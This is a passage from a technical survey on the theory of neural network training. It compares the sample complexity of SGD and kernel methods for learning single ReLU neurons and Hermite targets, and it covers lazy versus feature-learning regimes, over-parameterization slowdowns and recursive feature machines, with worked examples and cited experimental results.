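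The same calculation gives about d examples for k = 1 and d^(k−1) for k above 2. Online SGD therefore needs about d examples to learn a ReLU neuron, up to logarithmic factors. No method can succeed with far fewer, because v has d unknown coordinates.

The advantage of gradient descent shrinks to a factor of d when the target has exponent 3, as with y = He_3(z) = z³ − 3z, where z = v·x. A kernel needs about d³ examples to learn this target, and online SGD needs about d². If the hidden ReLU neurons have no biases, they have no degree-3 component, so the average first step doesn't move them towards v.

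Part of the slowness is a weakness of plain SGD. Joshi and colleagues show that its path hardly changes if we replace each input by its direction x/‖x‖, so it makes no use of the input's length. The length alone carries no information about v, but it helps in combination with the label. For y = He_3(v·x), the average of y·x is zero, yet

E[y·‖x‖²·x] = 6v.

Inputs that are longer than usual correlate positively with v and shorter ones negatively, and these correlations cancel without the factor ‖x‖². Algorithms that exploit this need only about d^(k/2) examples, or d^(3/2) here. One of them is SGD on a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over random changes to w.

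### Reusing examples

All these methods, smoothed or not, are correlational: they use the labels only through averages of y·h(x). A method that may transform the labels can do better. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·x is zero, but

E[y³·x] = 324v.

Cubing the labels turns a target of exponent 3 into one of exponent 1, and about d examples are then enough.

Gradient descent can produce such a transformation by itself if it takes two steps on the same examples. The first step on an example (x, y) adds η·y·σ'(w·x)·x to w, for a network with small output. This changes the neuron's weighted sum on that same example by η·y·σ'(w·x)·‖x‖². In the second step, the example's gradient is about

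y·σ'(w·x + η·y·σ'(w·x)·‖x‖²)·x,

and the label now also appears inside σ'. If σ' is a polynomial of degree 2 or more, expanding it gives a term with y³. A fresh example would not do this, because its inner product with x is only of order √d, while ‖x‖² is about d.

Since labels can be transformed, the information exponent can overstate how hard a target is. The generative exponent, which Damian, Pillaud-Vivien, Lee and Bruna introduced in 2024, corrects for this. It is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which

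E[He_k(z) given y]

is not zero for every value of y. For a polynomial target without noise, the generative exponent is at most 2, and it is 2 only if the polynomial is even. An even function gives z and −z the same label, so the label reveals nothing about the sign of z. For a ReLU neuron it is 1, the same as the information exponent, so reusing examples can save at most constants and logarithms.

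For He_3(v·x), the differences between the methods are large:

| Method | Examples, up to constants and logarithms | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Plain online SGD | d² | 10,000 |
| SGD on a smoothed loss | d^(3/2) | 1,000 |
| SGD that reuses each batch | d | 100 |

For some targets, such as y = z²·exp(−z²), which has a generative exponent of 4, no transformation of the labels makes learning easy. Most labels come from two values of z², one below 1 and one above, and their contributions to the average of z² − 1 for a given label cancel exactly.

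### Networks that reach the best known rate

For a generative exponent s, statistical query algorithms need about d^(s/2) examples, or d if that is larger. Work from 2024 showed that neural networks can match this bound for polynomial targets by reusing batches. For s ≥ 3, the best result for networks was d^(s−1), and it was unknown whether they could do better. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a training algorithm for networks that matches the lower bound for every s, up to logarithmic factors.

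The algorithm starts with about log d neurons in random directions and sets all output weights to the same tiny constant. Each round uses a fresh batch of examples and has four parts:

1. Make many copies of each neuron. Each copy is a random unit vector plus about d^(−1/4) times the neuron's current direction, rescaled to length 1.
2. Compute a gradient for every copy on every example.
3. Average the gradients over copies and examples, and subtract a correction that contains no information about v.
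4. Move the neuron along this average and rescale it to length 1.

After order log d rounds, a constant fraction of the neurons point almost exactly along v or −v.

The cosine between two copies is typically 1/√d. If the activation function has no components below degree s, their gradients on the same example have a correlation of only about d^(−(s−1)/2), so averaging them cancels most of the noise. The copies lean slightly towards the neuron's current direction, which keeps enough of the signal for each round to improve on the last. For z²·exp(−z²) in 100 dimensions, the number of examples needed falls from about a million with plain online SGD to about ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations with this target, the number of examples needed grew roughly like d², consistent with the theorem.

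This setup differs considerably from ordinary training. The value of s must be known in advance. In the construction that works for every s, the activation function is the Hermite polynomial of degree s, and a designed random loss replaces the squared loss. The inputs must be standard Gaussian, and the number of copies per neuron grows like d^((s+1)/2). The theorem covers only finding the direction, not the output layer, which is left for a later step.

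Chen and colleagues expect that a sufficiently wide network has enough random directions at initialization to make the fresh copies unnecessary, but they left open both the proof and whether single-pass SGD or gradient descent on a fixed dataset can reach the same rate. A later version of their paper cites a 2026 result by Wei and colleagues in which gradient descent with added noise, averaged over its path, imitates the smoothing. Wei and colleagues conjecture that the natural noise of small batches is enough.

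If v has only k non-zero entries and k is well below √d, a variant of the algorithm needs about k^s examples. For a ReLU neuron, s = 1, so it needs about k examples instead of d. They also conjecture that for s = 1 this holds for larger k and without any copies. Joshi and colleagues found that on inputs that are spherically symmetric but not Gaussian, the method that needs the fewest examples is not always the fastest.

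### Spare neurons slow down the end of training

Extra neurons have a cost even when they all find the right direction. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, trained the hidden weights of a network

max(0, w_1·x) + … + max(0, w_n·x)

on a target neuron without a bias, using the exact gradient for Gaussian inputs. With one neuron, the loss falls exponentially in the number of steps T. With two or more, it falls only like 1/T³.

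They explain this with two neurons that are mirror images of each other. Let u be a unit vector perpendicular to v, and let

w_1 = λv + μu and w_2 = λv − μu.

Training quickly brings λ to 1/2, so that w_1 + w_2 = v. From then on the network is exactly right on every input where both neurons are active, because the parts along u cancel, and on every input where neither is. It is wrong only in the thin wedges where exactly one of them is active. If θ is the angle between w_1 and v, these wedges hold a share of the inputs proportional to θ, and the error inside them is also proportional to θ. The squared error is therefore of order θ³ and its slope only of order θ². Following the gradient gives

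dθ/dt ≈ −θ²/π, and so θ ≈ π/t,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The squared error is then about 3.3/t³.

With steps of size 1, the two mirror-image neurons need about 150 steps to reach a squared error of 10⁻⁶ and 1,500 to reach 10⁻⁹. The single neuron in the earlier worked example needs about 12 and 17. The number of steps grows like a power of the inverse error instead of its logarithm, and in that sense the slowdown is exponential. Gradient descent still has an advantage over kernels. At an error of 1/(392d⁶), the accuracy in the theorem of Kamath and colleagues, the pair needs about 11·d² steps, which is polynomial in d.

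Some starting points avoid the slowdown. If all neurons start out identical, or all point along v, the loss falls exponentially. But Xu and Du proved that for gradient flow from a random start in high enough dimension, the loss stays above a constant times 1/t³ with high probability. They also proved that gradient descent reaches the target at this rate. First all the neurons turn towards v while still very short, then they grow together until their sum nearly matches v, and finally the slow phase begins.

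The convergence proof assumes initial weights of length at most about n^(−4226)·‖v‖. For two neurons this is around 10⁻¹²⁷², far too small for standard floating-point formats to represent. In simulations with much larger initial weights, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss still approached the same 1/T³ decay for every network with more than one neuron.

### Training both layers together

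Ordinary training updates all the weights and biases at once, from the same data. None of the proofs above for wide networks does this.

| Result | Hidden weights | Output weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | One large step | Ridge regression afterwards, on new data | None |
| Damian and colleagues | One large step | Gradient descent afterwards | Redrawn after the step |
| Chen and colleagues | Many steps with perturbed copies | Constant and tiny | None |
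| Xu and Du | Ordinary gradient descent | Constant, equal to 1 | None |

Damian and colleagues named training both layers jointly as an open direction, because the layers then depend on each other in ways that are hard to control. The two-neuron result in *When Both Layers Learn* covers joint training, but only for a linear target.

One result allows networks of any width and depth with every parameter trainable. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2025), in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery*, look at where training can end instead of following its path. Let W be the matrix of hidden weights and b the vector of biases, and consider any objective of the form

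f(W, b) = E[g(Wx + b)] + λ‖W‖²

with Gaussian x, smooth g and λ > 0. Integration by parts shows that the derivative of the first term with respect to W equals B·W, where B is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to b. Where the gradient vanishes, we therefore have

(B + 2λI)·W = 0.

At a local minimum, B has no negative eigenvalues, so B + 2λI is invertible and W must be zero.

To apply this to a target neuron, we can split x into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't affect the label, so it is pure noise, and the argument applies to the hidden weights in those directions. At every local minimum those weights are zero, so every hidden neuron points along v or −v. Gradient descent with a little added noise reaches, in polynomially many steps, points where this approximately holds.

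The argument needs trainable biases because B consists of derivatives with respect to them. An earlier result by other researchers kept the biases fixed and needed a large penalty λ. Here λ can be arbitrarily small, although a smaller λ requires longer training. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, which excludes the plain ReLU. It also does not bound the loss at such a point, since a network whose hidden weights are all zero satisfies the conclusion too.

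## What does the gap say about lazy training?

In the previous section, gradient descent turned the hidden neurons of a wide network towards v, but the hidden neurons of a very similar network hardly move in the convergence proofs of 2018. The main difference is the scaling factor in front of the sum of m neurons. Those proofs use 1/√m, which lets tiny movements add up to a useful change in the output. With 1/m instead, each neuron has to move a distance of order 1.

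### When the slope hardly changes

Training is lazy if the output changes a lot while its derivatives with respect to the weights change very little. Take a model h(w) with a single weight that starts at w_0 and has to reach the target value y. The weight must travel a distance of about |h(w_0) − y|/|h'(w_0)|. Over that distance, the slope changes by about |h''(w_0)| times the distance. Dividing by the slope itself gives the relative change

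κ = |h(w_0) − y|·|h''(w_0)|/h'(w_0)².

Chizat and colleagues derived this criterion for any number of weights, with norms in place of absolute values. Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1, though it can also be lazy when κ is large.

For example, let h(w) = α·(w² − 1), starting at w = 1, with a target value of 1. Then κ = 1/(2α).

| α | κ | Final w | Final w in the linear approximation | Change in slope |
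|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4142 | 1.5 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.0488 | 1.05 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00499 | 1.005 | 0.5% |

Subtracting 1 is essential because it makes the initial output zero. With h(w) = α·w² instead, a large α would also increase the initial error, and κ would stay near 1/2.

This example isn't specific to neural networks. Chizat and colleagues proved that for any smooth model whose output starts at zero, over a fixed training time, the weights move a distance of order 1/α and stay within order 1/α² of the path the linear approximation would take.

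### Two neurons that turn or stay put

A pair of ReLU neurons shows what this can cost. Let

N(x) = max(0, w_1·x) − max(0, w_2·x),

and start both weight vectors at the same point, at right angles to a unit vector v and with length ρ. The output starts at zero, and the target is max(0, v·x) with Gaussian inputs. The gradient formula from the single-neuron case gives the first step of size 1. It moves w_1 by 0.25 along v and 0.16 along its own direction, and it moves w_2 by the opposite amounts. These numbers do not depend on ρ.

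If ρ = 0.01, this step almost entirely determines the direction of w_1, which is now about 34 degrees from v. After six steps, w_1 is close to v, w_2 is close to zero, and the squared error is about 0.0004.

If ρ = 100, the same step turns each vector by 0.14 degrees. The squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.324, the lowest value possible while both neurons keep their initial gates. After that, the force that turns the pair towards v is proportional to the tiny angle between the two vectors, and at that rate, turning them all the way would take more than 100,000 steps. Because of ReLU's scaling property, starting with vectors of length 100 is equivalent to starting with unit vectors and multiplying the output by 100, once the step size is adjusted.

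Chizat and colleagues saw the same effect in a larger simulation. They trained a network of 50 neurons on 1,000 examples to learn a sum of three ReLU neurons in 100 dimensions. As they increased the size of the initial weights, the test error rose until it levelled off at the error of the linearized network.

### Output scale, initial weights and width

There are several ways to make a network lazy. One can multiply its output by a large factor, start with large weights, or widen it with a suitable factor in front of the sum. For a two-layer network of m neurons with factor s(m), Chizat and colleagues bound the expected κ by a constant times

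1/√m + 1/(m·s(m)).

With s = 1/√m, both terms shrink as the network gets wider. With s = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 at any width. In simulations with the three-neuron target, test error rose with width for s = 1/√m and stayed near zero for s = 1/m.

The size of the initial weights can even decide which of several perfect fits training finds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyzed a linear predictor β_1·x_1 + … + β_d·x_d in which each coefficient is a difference of squares, β_i = p_i² − q_i², and every p_i and q_i starts at α. Suppose there is one training example, x = (2, 1), with label 2. Infinitely many coefficient pairs fit it. Their formula gives the pair that gradient flow reaches:

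- for large α, (0.8, 0.4), the fit with the smallest sum of squares, which a kernel method would also choose;
- for α = 1, about (0.80, 0.39);
- for α = 0.1, about (0.95, 0.10);
- for α = 0.01, about (0.995, 0.01), close to (1, 0), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values.

This matters when only a few inputs are relevant. If r of the d true coefficients are non-zero, training from small initial weights needs on the order of r·log d examples, while training from large ones needs on the order of d. But w = 0 is a saddle point of the loss, so training that starts very close to it is slow at first. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the largest weights that still lead to good generalization.

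In their analysis of matrix factorization, the model U·Vᵀ has inner width k and initial output of size σ, and the transition to lazy training occurs around σ·√k = 1. A wide enough model can therefore be lazy even if its initial output is close to zero.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied fully connected networks whose weight multipliers, initial weights and learning rate scale as powers of the width n. As n tends to infinity, some choices of these powers make the output blow up, and some leave it unchanged by training. With any other choice, in the limit, either the last hidden layer changes during training or the network follows kernel gradient descent, but never both. They proved this for tanh and for a smooth approximation to ReLU, with a number of training steps that does not grow with n.

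The two cases differ in how much the activations of the last hidden layer change during training, which is of order n^(−r) at width n. The NTK scaling has r = 1/2, so the change vanishes as the width grows. The default scaling in common software also has r = 1/2 when the learning rate is small enough for stable training. The 1/m scaling of a two-layer network has r = 0, so infinite width alone does not make a network a kernel method. Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrization, a scaling that keeps r = 0 at any depth.

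### What a lazy proof can show

Lazy analysis does prove that wide networks learn something useful. Yehudai and Shamir give a positive result (Theorem 3.1) in the same paper as their lower bounds. It covers a two-layer network N without biases, with both layers trained by stochastic gradient descent. The inputs have length at most 1 and may follow any distribution, the labels y are +1 or −1, and the loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·N(x)). The activation function must be analytic (equal to its Taylor series), which excludes ReLU, though they discuss related results for it. Given enough neurons and steps, at some point during training the network's expected loss is at most ε above that of any polynomial of degree k that has bounded coefficients and uses only degrees that appear in the activation function's Taylor series.

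The proof has three steps:

1. With a very small learning rate, the hidden weights stay close to their random initial values, so the network does almost as well as the best predictor with small coefficients on the initial random features.
2. With r random features, sums over features approximate averages over all possible hidden weights, with an error of order 1/√r.
3. Every polynomial of degree k is such an average. Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal under the uniform distribution of the initial weights, provide the required weighting.

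The third step is what makes the numbers so large. The weighting can reach a size of

β = α^k·(A/a)^k·(12d)^(2k²),

where α now bounds the coefficients of the polynomial, and a and A bound the Taylor coefficients of the activation function from below and above. The theorem requires

r ≥ (64·β⁶·L²/ε⁴)·log(1/δ)

neurons, where L bounds the slope of the activation function and δ is the allowed probability of failure, and 4β²/ε² training steps.

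For d = 10 and k = 2, β is 120⁸ even if its other constants are 1. If L, ε and the logarithm are also 1, the theorem requires 64·120⁴⁸, or about 4·10¹⁰¹, neurons. The guarantee is trivial at ε = 1, because always predicting zero gives a hinge loss of 1. At ε = 0.1, the theorem requires 4·10¹⁰⁵ neurons and 7·10³⁵ steps. A quadratic polynomial in ten variables has only 66 coefficients, which one could fit directly.

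Since β⁶ grows like d^(12k²), the width is polynomial in d for any fixed degree k, which is what the theorem was meant to show. The huge numbers come from the proof technique. Ghorbani and colleagues obtained sharper results for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where degree k requires slightly more than d^k random features.

### What the lower bound rules out

If a network of polynomial width learns a class of targets by staying near its linear approximation, then polynomially many fixed features fit those targets almost as well. The lower bound of Kamath and colleagues implies that such a class cannot include all the neurons in their theorem. Therefore, if a network of polynomial width learns all of those neurons, its features must have changed during training.

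This does not show how networks behave on real data. A network could remain lazy in practice if fixed features handle its tasks well, and they handle many targets well at moderate accuracy. For example, for a unit-norm neuron without a bias in 100 dimensions, the polynomials of degree 8 or less have 3.5·10¹¹ terms and leave a squared error of 0.0018, which is 0.4% of the neuron's mean square. By the spherical harmonics bound, even the best set of a trillion fixed features leaves an average squared error of about 0.0015. If an error of that size is acceptable, and there is enough data to fit so many coefficients, this neuron does not require feature learning.

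Leaving the lazy regime does not always help. In the earlier example with inputs along the coordinate axes, a linear model fits the data perfectly, but gradient descent on a single ReLU neuron gets stuck.

One can also describe any network trained by gradient flow as a kernel machine. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a kernel that integrates the inner product of two examples' loss gradients over the course of training. The final loss on an example z is exactly its initial loss minus the average of this kernel between z and the training examples. This identity holds whether or not training is lazy. The lower bounds do not apply to this kernel, because it depends on the path of the weights and therefore on the labels.

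### Lazy and ordinary training on images

Whether practical networks are lazy is an empirical question. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups compared lazy and non-lazy training, mostly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes.

Chizat and colleagues subtracted the initial output of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, from its output and multiplied the difference by factors from 1 to 10⁷. Test accuracy dropped as the factor grew and then levelled off. They also trained wider versions of two networks with the factor 10⁷ and checked that the ReLUs were active on the same inputs after training as before.

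| Network | Lazy training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times as many channels | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, 7 times as many channels | 56.7% | 91.0% |

Most of the gap in the table comes from these particular linearized networks and not from fixed features in general, so it overstates the advantage of feature learning. Other methods with fixed features had reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the same dataset. The lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on it. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a badly conditioned linear problem, in which gradient descent makes very slow progress in some directions.

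Computing the kernel exactly avoids the optimization problem. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) gives an efficient way to compute the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Arora, Du and colleagues used it to solve the resulting regression directly. For comparison, they trained finite networks with 1,024 channels per layer, without data augmentation or batch normalization. Half of the architectures used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer.

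| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The kernel did better than the trained network for four of the ten architectures, all shallow, though the 3-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data. The deeper networks did better than their kernels, and with pooling the difference was 5 to 7 points. Pooling improved the kernel by 6 to 13 points, so the choice of architecture mattered at least as much as whether the features could change during training.

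Woodworth and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 5,000 hidden neurons on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and varied only the size of the initial weights. They trained each network until it classified every training image correctly. The test error was about 1.4% when they multiplied the standard initial weights by 2 or less, and about 2.4% when they multiplied them by 50 or more. Training only the output layer gave 2.7%. Slow optimization cannot explain the difference, since all the fully trained networks fitted the training data. The standard initialization was just outside the kernel regime.

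### Small datasets and large ones

The kernel is often more accurate than a neural network when there are few training examples. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, tested the NTK of fully connected networks on 90 small classification datasets. Its average accuracy was 81.95%, compared with 81.56% for random forests, previously the strongest method on this benchmark, and 81.02% for finite networks with the NTK scaling. They suggest that the kernel benefits from having no random initialization, whereas a finite network's predictions vary from run to run because of its random initialization.

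They also trained on small random subsets of CIFAR-10. The table compares the kernel of a 14-layer convolutional network with ResNet-34, a finite network with a different architecture.

| Training images | Kernel | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| 80 | 25.5% | 23.3% |
| 320 | 36.6% | 33.2% |
| 640 | 42.6% | 41.7% |
| 1,280 | 48.9% | 49.1% |

At 1,280 images, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. One would expect such a reversal if the network's error falls faster as the dataset grows.

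Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured this rate for telling dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10. They fitted the test error to a power law, n^(−β) for n examples. β was 0.307 for a convolutional network, 0.213 for its infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the linearized network of the same finite width. Halving the error therefore takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times as much for the linearized network.

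The network kept its advantage when the learning rate changed. Its exponent was 0.333 with a learning rate three times the original and 0.262 with a tenth of the original. Width made little difference either, with exponents of 0.276 for networks a quarter as wide and 0.279 for networks sixteen times as wide. All these networks used the NTK scaling, so they must become kernel methods at infinite width. Vyas and colleagues saw this begin to happen with a fixed training set of 4,000 images. As they widened the network, its test error first fell and then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. Making a network wider can therefore reduce its accuracy, unless the scaling changes as Yang and Hu propose.

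These experiments show that for some ordinary image tasks, networks of practical width are well outside the lazy regime and benefit from being outside it. The networks and datasets are tiny by 2026 standards, and none of the experiments involves language models. The scaling exponents come from one architecture on one task, although Vyas and colleagues found similar behavior on photographs of house numbers.

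### Can a lazy network learn features?

Researchers disagree about what such results imply about features. In the NTK limit, training does not change the function each hidden neuron computes, so a neuron that detects cars after training must already have detected them at initialization. Critics of the NTK as a model of deep learning conclude that it cannot explain transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a second one from less data. Yang and Hu prove a version of this claim for networks whose output layer is replaced with a new one after the first task. In the NTK limit, such a network does no better on the second task than a randomly initialized one, even when all the other layers continue to train. In their experiment with word embeddings, the NTK's vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, but networks that learned features separated the two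 groups.

Defenders of the NTK reply that a feature could be a weighted sum of many neurons rather than a single one, and that tiny coordinated changes can add up. They also point out that a network that keeps its output layer starts the second task from a different function, which can affect the solution it finds. They find it implausible that the NTK could match real networks on many tasks and still miss something as basic as features.

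In a two-layer network with m hidden neurons and output weights a_i/√m, lazy training changes each neuron's output by order 1/√m. The weighted sum of these outputs, which is the network's output, changes by order 1. If random signs replace the a_i, the changes mostly cancel and the sum changes only by order 1/√m, or about 0.01 for ten thousand neurons. Although the network's output changes, the inner products between hidden-layer activations stay the same in the limit of infinite width. A new output layer trained by least squares with a penalty on its squared norm depends on the hidden layer only through those inner products.

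The second reply is correct, but it allows only a weak kind of transfer. Suppose a lazy network has learned max(0, v·x) for a unit vector v, and the second task has the target |v·x|. The network keeps its old function as a starting point and still has to learn the difference,

|v·x| − max(0, v·x) = max(0, −v·x).

The second target is another neuron of the same norm, so it is exactly as hard to learn with a rotation-invariant kernel as the first. If the second target is −max(0, v·x), starting from the old function raises the initial squared error to 2, compared with 0.5 for a network whose output is zero. A network whose hidden neurons have turned towards v avoids both problems because it only has to refit its output weights, as in the transfer experiment of Damian and colleagues.

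## Can a kernel method catch up if its kernel adapts to the data?

A linear fit captures most of a ReLU neuron that has no bias. When the neuron is scaled so that its labels have mean square 1, and the loss is half the squared error, always predicting zero has a loss of 0.5, while the best linear function plus a constant has a loss of 0.09. The difference, 0.41, is the edge of the linear fit. A positive bias makes the edge larger and a negative bias makes it smaller. For a neuron that is active on only 2.3% of inputs, the edge is 0.05.

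The linear fit also gives the direction of v, which a kernel method can use if its kernel changes after the first fit.

### Does gradient descent need the kernel to have an edge?

Malach and colleagues asked whether gradient descent can succeed when the tangent kernel at initialization does no better than predicting zero. The answer depends on what the network outputs before training.

Let C² be an upper bound, over all weights and inputs, on the squared output plus the squared length of the output's gradient. Real training estimates gradients from examples, so each step may use any vector within a distance τ of the true gradient of the loss. With m examples, τ is of order C/√m. Gradient descent counts as successful only if it reaches a low loss for every allowed choice of these vectors.

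Theorem 1 covers networks that start with output zero on every input. If gradient descent on such a network ends anywhere below the loss of the zero predictor, the tangent kernel has an edge of at least

τ²/(2C²)

for squared loss. To see why, suppose the first gradient were shorter than τ. Zero would then be an acceptable estimate of it, the weights might never move, and training would fail. So the first gradient has length at least τ. The linear model u·∇f_θ0(x) has the same output and the same gradient at u = 0 as the network. Moving u a distance a against the gradient changes the loss by at most −aτ + a²C²/2, and a = τ/C² gives the bound.

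If m examples are enough for gradient descent, the tangent kernel is guaranteed an edge of order 1/m. So when m is polynomial, the guaranteed edge shrinks no faster than polynomially.

### A parity with a tiny edge

An edge that small can be nearly useless for prediction but still enough for gradient descent. In one of Malach and colleagues' examples, each input consists of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of an unknown set of k of them. Most inputs are uniformly random, but a fraction α come from a distribution in which each bit has mean ½.

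Suppose n = 128, k = 7 and α = 0.01. The average of y·x_j is α/2^(k−1), or 0.00016, if bit j belongs to the product, and a quarter of that if it does not. The network has one trainable weight per bit. When the weights are near zero, it computes roughly 2θ·x, but once some weights reach 3/n, it outputs the product of the corresponding bits. A single gradient step of the right size moves the weights for bits in the product to about 4/n and the others to about 1/n, and the loss drops to zero.

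At the start of training, the tangent kernel is linear, and its edge is at most α/2 = 0.005. Other kernels do hardly any better. There are 94.5 billion ways to choose 7 bits out of 128, and by the counting argument for fixed features, even 100 million features have an edge of at most 0.0055 for at least one of those choices. Because the signal is weak, gradient descent does need many examples, on the order of 160 million to estimate an average to within α/2^k.

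Malach and colleagues designed this network for the proof. They also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons on the same kind of data, again with n = 128 and k = 7. It learned the parity whenever α was positive.

### Starting from a non-zero output

Without the condition on the starting output, the kernel's edge can vanish. In a second example, a fraction 1 − α of the inputs are uniformly random, and their label is the parity of an unknown set I of two or more bits. The other inputs are all the same string, which has +1 at the positions in I and −1 elsewhere, and their labels are coin flips. A learner can therefore find I from the inputs alone, because the bits in I have mean α and the others have mean −α. No single bit is correlated with the label.

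A network whose output starts at zero and is linear in x to first order gets no signal here. Malach and colleagues instead start theirs at −1. The error −1 − y is then negative on average, so the gradient contains the average of x, which differs between the bits in I and the rest. One gradient step again separates the two groups and reduces the loss to α. For any fixed set of p features, there is such a problem on which its edge is at most p/(2·(2ⁿ − n − 1)). For n = 100 and p = 10²⁰, this bound is below 10⁻¹⁰.

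This example is hard only for kernels chosen without knowledge of the input distribution. Theorem 2 shows that some kernel has an edge if it may depend on the inputs. The candidates are the tangent kernels collected while running gradient descent with every label replaced by zero. If none of them had an edge, the true labels would change each gradient by less than τ, so training could follow the same path without using the labels.

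For a ReLU neuron, Gaussian inputs carry no information about v, so the kernel has to adapt to the labels.

### Where the single neuron stands among other separations

Malach and colleagues also surveyed earlier proofs that gradient descent outperforms kernels in a table, including results by Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li (2019 and 2020), and Daniely and Malach (2020). The table's losses are scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5, except in the row for Daniely and Malach, where it gives 1 because they used the hinge loss.

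| Target | Result | Kernels' loss is at least | Loss of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron with a bias | Yehudai and Shamir; Kamath and colleagues | order 1/d⁶ | tends to 0 |
| ReLU neuron, rotation-invariant kernel with d^c examples | Ghorbani and colleagues | a constant depending on c | tends to 0 |
| Sum of d absolute-value neurons | Li, Ma and Zhang | order 1/d | below 1/d^(1+δ) for a small δ |
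| A few selected bits plus a small multiple of their product | Allen-Zhu and Li, 2019 | about √ε | below ε |
| Deep network with quadratic activations | Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020 | order 1/d^0.01 | tends to 0 |
| Sparse parity whose inputs reveal the bits | Daniely and Malach | 1/3 | polynomially small |
| Parity of biased bits | Malach and colleagues | 0.5 minus a polynomially small edge | 0 |
| Parity of any size whose inputs reveal the bits | Malach and colleagues | 0.5 minus an exponentially small edge | below any chosen ε |

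For the first row, Malach and colleagues give 1/d⁸ because they divide by the largest bias the theorem allows. The hard neuron's weight norm is the better scale because its hyperplane must pass close to the origin. In 2021 they did not yet count this row as a separation because Vardi and colleagues' guarantee for neurons with a bias had not appeared.

In all the earlier results, kernels keep an edge of at least 0.1. In Allen-Zhu and Li's 2019 example, a kernel can learn the selected bits but not their product, while a trained network finds the bits and then builds the product from them. The linear part of a ReLU neuron plays a similar role to the selected bits.

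### Refitting with a better kernel

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, turned this kind of learning in stages into a kernel algorithm, the recursive feature machine. Its kernel is

K_M(x, x') = exp(−γ·√((x − x')ᵀM(x − x'))),

where the matrix M, at first the identity, determines how much each direction counts towards the distance between two inputs. The algorithm repeats two steps:

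1. Fit a predictor f to the training data with the kernel K_M.
2. Replace M with the average of ∇f(x)·∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs.

This average, M, is called the average gradient outer product. For a unit vector u, uᵀMu is the mean squared slope of f in the direction u, so directions in which f barely changes have little effect on the next fit.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the target be max(0, x_1), and let the training inputs be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with labels 1, 1, 0 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, use the kernel (1 + xᵀMx')². With M equal to the identity, the exact fit is

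f(x) = 1/6 + x_1/2 + x_1²/6 + x_2²/6.

The target does not depend on x_2, but x_1² and x_2² both equal 1 on all four inputs, so the fit divides the constant ½ equally among three terms. The slopes of f are ½ + x_1/3 and x_2/3. Their mean squares, 13/36 and 4/36, are the diagonal entries of M, and the off-diagonal entries are zero because the product of the slopes averages to zero. Scaling M so that its diagonal adds up to 2 and refitting gives the second row below, and repeating this gives the third.

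| Fit | Diagonal of M | Predictor | Value at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.167 + 0.5x_1 + 0.167x_1² + 0.167x_2² | 2.33 |
| 2 | 1.53 and 0.47 | 0.140 + 0.5x_1 + 0.328x_1² + 0.031x_2² | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.99 and 0.01 | 0.101 + 0.5x_1 + 0.399x_1² + 0.00001x_2² | 1.00 |

The correct value at (1, 3) is 1. After two updates, x_2 has almost no influence, but the predictor is still a parabola in x_1 and gives 2.7 instead of 2 at (2, 0). The exponential kernel can also fit the kink, given enough data along the remaining direction.

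Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on photographs of airplanes and trucks. Each photograph had a small star in one corner, and the star's color indicated the class. The first fit classified every training image correctly but only 55.8% of the test images. After several updates, M concentrated on the star, and test accuracy reached 100%. On 121 tabular datasets, the method averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without updates, 82.7% for the NTK and 79.4% for neural networks.

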